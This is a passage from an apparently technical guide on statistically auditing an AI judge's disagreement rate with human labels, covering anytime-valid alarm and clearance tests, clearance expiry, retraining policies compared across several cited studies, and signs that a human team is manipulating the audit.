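The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. On the first day, a judge with an unacceptable 10% disagreement rate has at least a 98% chance of raising no alarm, because 20 labels rarely contain enough disagreements to trigger one. After each label, the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas outputs either "continue" or "reject and stop", and neither output clears the judge.

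*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets a model run normally only while an upper confidence limit on its recent error rate is below a set threshold. Otherwise the model abstains or its cases go to people, and the controller moves on to a rollback or retraining, with a compulsory wait between such major changes. On two image benchmarks and a synthetic stream, the controller almost never let the model run while it was unsafe, with moderate overhead. With 20 labels a day, such a controller would be slow, because the recent period has to contain roughly nine days of labels before even a good judge can be shown to have an error rate below 10%. The approach therefore suits a new judge that takes over gradually, or a task with many labels.

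A team may use up its label budget before either test reaches a threshold. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on model updates, treat stopping without a decision as a legitimate result that leaves the limit on wrong decisions intact. Suppose the budget is 200 labels and 14 of them are disagreements. An honest report would give:

- the verdict, "undecided";
- the observed rate of 7%, with a confidence sequence (the uniform mixture) from 2.4% to 15.0%;
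- an alarm wealth of 0.7 and a clearance wealth of 1.4, with the thresholds of 20;
- the number of labels still pending or missing.

If the team gets money for more labels next quarter, it can resume both accounts where they stopped, provided the judge and the question are the same. It could not do this with a fixed-size test.

### When a clearance should expire

A clearance is evidence about the cases people labelled, and it becomes less relevant as new cases arrive. The written plan should therefore give it an end date and list the events that end it earlier, such as a new model version, a new prompt, revised guidelines or a new type of case. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* recommends locking the judge's version and fully validating every update before release. It also suggests an alert when results on a fixed set of test cases move more than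 5% from their baseline.

Thirty days is a workable period in the running example, since a good judge takes about nine days to renew. Each renewal should start a new account with labels from the current period, because labels collected while the judge was good could otherwise clear it after it has become bad.

With a threshold of 20, each renewal has at most a 5% chance of clearing a judge that is at 10%. But a judge that stays at 10% all year goes through twelve renewals, and its chance of passing at least one could be as high as 46%. To limit that chance to 5% for the whole year, the team has to raise the threshold to 240, and each renewal then takes about 330 labels, or just over 16 days. The lower threshold may be enough if a wrong clearance can do harm for only a month.

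### Matching the response to the cause

The alarm test can't tell the team what went wrong. Li points out that acting on the wrong cause is expensive in both directions, since the team may roll back a healthy product or ignore a real decline because it blames the judge. The previous section describes how to find the cause. The response then depends on it:

| Cause | Likely response | When it fails |
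|---|---|---|
| The provider or the team changed the model or prompt | Roll back to the earlier version | The provider has withdrawn that version |
| The written standard changed | Rewrite the prompt or retune the judge | Reviewers apply the new standard inconsistently |
| New cases are harder, but the judge's confidence still identifies them | Raise the confidence threshold and hand more cases to people | Too few people |
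| New cases need knowledge the judge lacks | Retrain on recent labels | Too few labels, or another change soon afterwards |
| The judge's input doesn't contain the answer | Give the judge more information, or let people decide | People lack the information too |

A drop in agreement may also come from errors in the human labels. At Meta, according to Luo and Gao, such a drop starts an investigation of both the judge and the human reviewers. The judge and a reviewer first label a case independently. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and makes the final decision. This is a sensible way to settle individual cases, but the final labels may make the judge look better than it is, because only disagreements get the extra review and the judge's reasoning may persuade the second reviewer. The audit should use the initial independent labels or send some agreements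 through the same review.

Katz suggests checking whether retraining would help by training a small "shadow" model on recent data and comparing it with the deployed model on other recent cases. If the shadow model does clearly better, retraining is promising. If both do badly, the problem probably lies in the inputs, the labels or the software around the model.

Some tasks have a low ceiling on accuracy. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) trained a model to rate the truth of political statements on a six-point scale, but it gave the right rating only 32% of the time. Even among its 20 most confident answers, at most 65% were correct, so no confidence threshold could have selected cases with 90% accuracy. Other researchers had reached about the same accuracy from the statements alone, which suggests that more training on the same inputs would not have helped much.

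### Moving the threshold or retraining

Brom and Weigang also compared ways of responding to a change. Their model sorted users' requests into categories and handed a case to people if its confidence was below a threshold. The aim was 95% accuracy on the cases the model decided itself. Each simulated stream had 9,000 requests and changed somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. Labels came from all the cases handed to people and a random 5% of the rest. The table gives the share of 500-request periods after the change in which accuracy was below 95%, averaged over 60 streams for each change:

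| Response | New topics | Two pairs of categories swapped | New language (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% | 3% |
| Retraining after every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 26% |
| Retraining when random checks show low accuracy | 86% | 93% | 0% |
| Resetting the threshold in every period | 37% | 21% | 0% |

Resetting the threshold worked best when the change was harmful, and it had the lowest total cost of the nine methods tested. But it required about three to four times as many human labels as retraining on evidence, because it sent more cases to people. Accuracy was still too low in 37% of the periods after new topics appeared, and Brom and Weigang conclude that a decline of this size calls for a human decision about the model. The comparison of these two methods was exploratory. In the preregistered test, retraining on evidence was no better than retraining on a schedule.

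The random checks supplied only about 25 labels per period, so the evidence-based method was slow to start retraining. It typically took another 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 after the category swap. An audit that gives a judge 20 labels a day has the same problem. The last column shows a different risk, because scheduled retraining made low-accuracy periods much more common even though the new language hardly affected the original model.

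### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, gives the strongest evidence in favour of a schedule. The study made 3,933 simulated runs with a simple linear classifier, on artificial data and on records of network attacks and loan defaults. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a retrained model took effect only after a delay. The table shows accuracy after the change on the artificial data, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

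| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| When the recent error rate passes a threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| When a statistical detector finds a change | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

Scheduled retraining clearly performed better when changes were sudden or gradual. It appeared to do worse when changes recurred, but that difference was not statistically significant. Dasari therefore recommends periodic retraining as the default for fixed models. When the model instead learned a little from every new label, the choice of policy made no practical difference.

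The two alarm-based policies failed for opposite reasons. The error threshold reacted to noise and used 66% to 77% of its retrainings before anything had changed. The detector triggered too rarely and used only 30% of its allowance under gradual change. When retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, every other retraining was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 allowed retrainings took place.

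These results are weaker evidence about AI judges. Correct labels arrived immediately for every case, and every stream contained a change, so scheduled retraining was never tested on a stream that didn't need it. The error threshold did not correct for repeated looks, so its early false alarms were to be expected. An anytime-valid alarm would have triggered fewer unnecessary retrainings, although it might have reacted later. Retraining a judge also ends its current clearance, so monthly retraining in the running example would leave the judge uncleared for at least nine days of every month.

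Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, combine a schedule with an alarm. They split the training data into three parts and train three models, leaving out a different part each time. For each model, a betting test checks whether new cases still look like the part left out. Under their fixed schedule, the team retrains on the planned date, or earlier if one of these happens:

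1. At least two of the three tests reach a wealth of 100. Each does so falsely with a probability of at most 1%, so the expected number of false crossings is at most 0.03. Two crossings at once therefore have a probability of at most 1.5%.
2. At least two of three CUSUM detectors reach a higher threshold, which simulations set so that each has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm before the planned date. This adds at most another 1.5%.

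The chance of retraining early when nothing has changed is thus at most 3%. The variable schedule has no planned date, and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors eventually trigger a retraining. In simulations of one such detector with a target of one million cases, the average time to an alarm was 1.1 million cases, but the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 million. A team that has to book people or computing time would find the fixed schedule easier.

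Vovk and colleagues tested the alarms on models trained to predict the quality of white wines and then given red ones. With a threshold of 100, a single test on a neural network typically raised the alarm after 55 red wines. With a less suitable model and a measure that ignored the direction of the errors, the alarm took 720 wines, and at least a quarter of the runs gave no alarm within 1,000. The fastest test took 29 wines and used only their chemical measurements, not their quality. This supports Podkopaev and Ramdas's objection that such tests also react to harmless changes. The paper does not study what happens after retraining.

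It seems reasonable to plan a review of an AI judge every six months, say, and to act sooner if the alarm test against the 5% bar raises an alarm. At the review, the team retrains only if a shadow model or a revised prompt does better than the current judge on labels not used to develop either.

### Starting again after a change

A new version of the judge needs new accounts, each starting at 1, and the old clearance no longer applies. The same is true after a rollback, because the older version was cleared on older cases.

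The team can avoid a gap by running the new version in the background on the same cases as the old one. It can then score both versions against the same human labels and clear a good new version in about nine days, before it takes over.

Comparing two versions can take even fewer labels. Zhou and colleagues' method needs labels only where two versions of a model give different answers, since the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If a new judge changes 1% of the verdicts, we know even without labels that its disagreement rate is at most one percentage point higher than the old one's. For larger changes, the method tests whether the update is better, worse or within a tolerance. Its threshold for a 5% error rate is 40 instead of 20, because two of the claims it tests can be true at once. A new judge that matches the old one must still pass the clearance test.

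A team can't use the same labels to retrain a judge and to certify the result. Suppose it tries ten prompts, each with a true disagreement rate of 10%, on the same 200 labels. Each prompt has about a 3% chance of 12 or fewer disagreements, the most allowed to pass at a single planned look. If their errors were independent, at least one prompt would pass about 28% of the time. The simplest protection is to freeze the new version and test it only on cases that arrive afterwards. After new topics appeared in Brom and Weigang's experiment, the evidence-based method did better once it reset its threshold on cases it had not used for retraining.

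Repeated attempts also need a shared error budget, so that a series of bad versions doesn't get a fresh 5% chance each time. The shrinking budgets for scheduled restarts, 0.05/(k(k + 1)) for attempt k, work here too:

| Attempt | Error budget | Threshold | Labels to clear a 5% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 221 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 287 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 240 | 328 |

Handing doubtful cases to people also changes the question, because the judge now decides a different set of cases. In the earlier example, its disagreement rate is 5% on the remaining cases but would still be about 10% on the whole stream. A clearance for the reduced role needs its own account, with labels drawn at random only from the cases the judge still decides. If the team pooled 200 labels from the handed-over cases with 20 random labels, the apparent disagreement rate would be about 50%. Brom and Weigang's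 monitors likewise used only the random checks.

### Signs of a failing audit

Changing the bar after seeing the results is probably the clearest sign that a team is choosing the audit's outcome, for example by raising the acceptable rate from 5% to 7% in the week when alarm wealth reaches 15. Restarting the account without a new judge version or new guidelines has the same effect, because it discards the evidence collected so far. A dated log of every bar, restart and judge version makes both easy to spot.

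Other signs are less obvious:

- Disagreements almost disappear after reviewers begin to see the judge's verdict before giving their own.
- The backlog of pending labels grows, and most of them are for difficult cases.
- "No alarm" appears in reports as "passed".
- Every alarm leads to retraining, but nobody records a cause.

Teams that routinely override alarms have stopped auditing in practice. One alarm at a wealth of 20 may be bad luck, since an acceptable judge has up to a 5% chance of causing it. But if the team dismisses that alarm and starts a new test, then does the same after a second alarm and gets a third, chance is a poor explanation. The probability that an acceptable judge would cause all three is at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.
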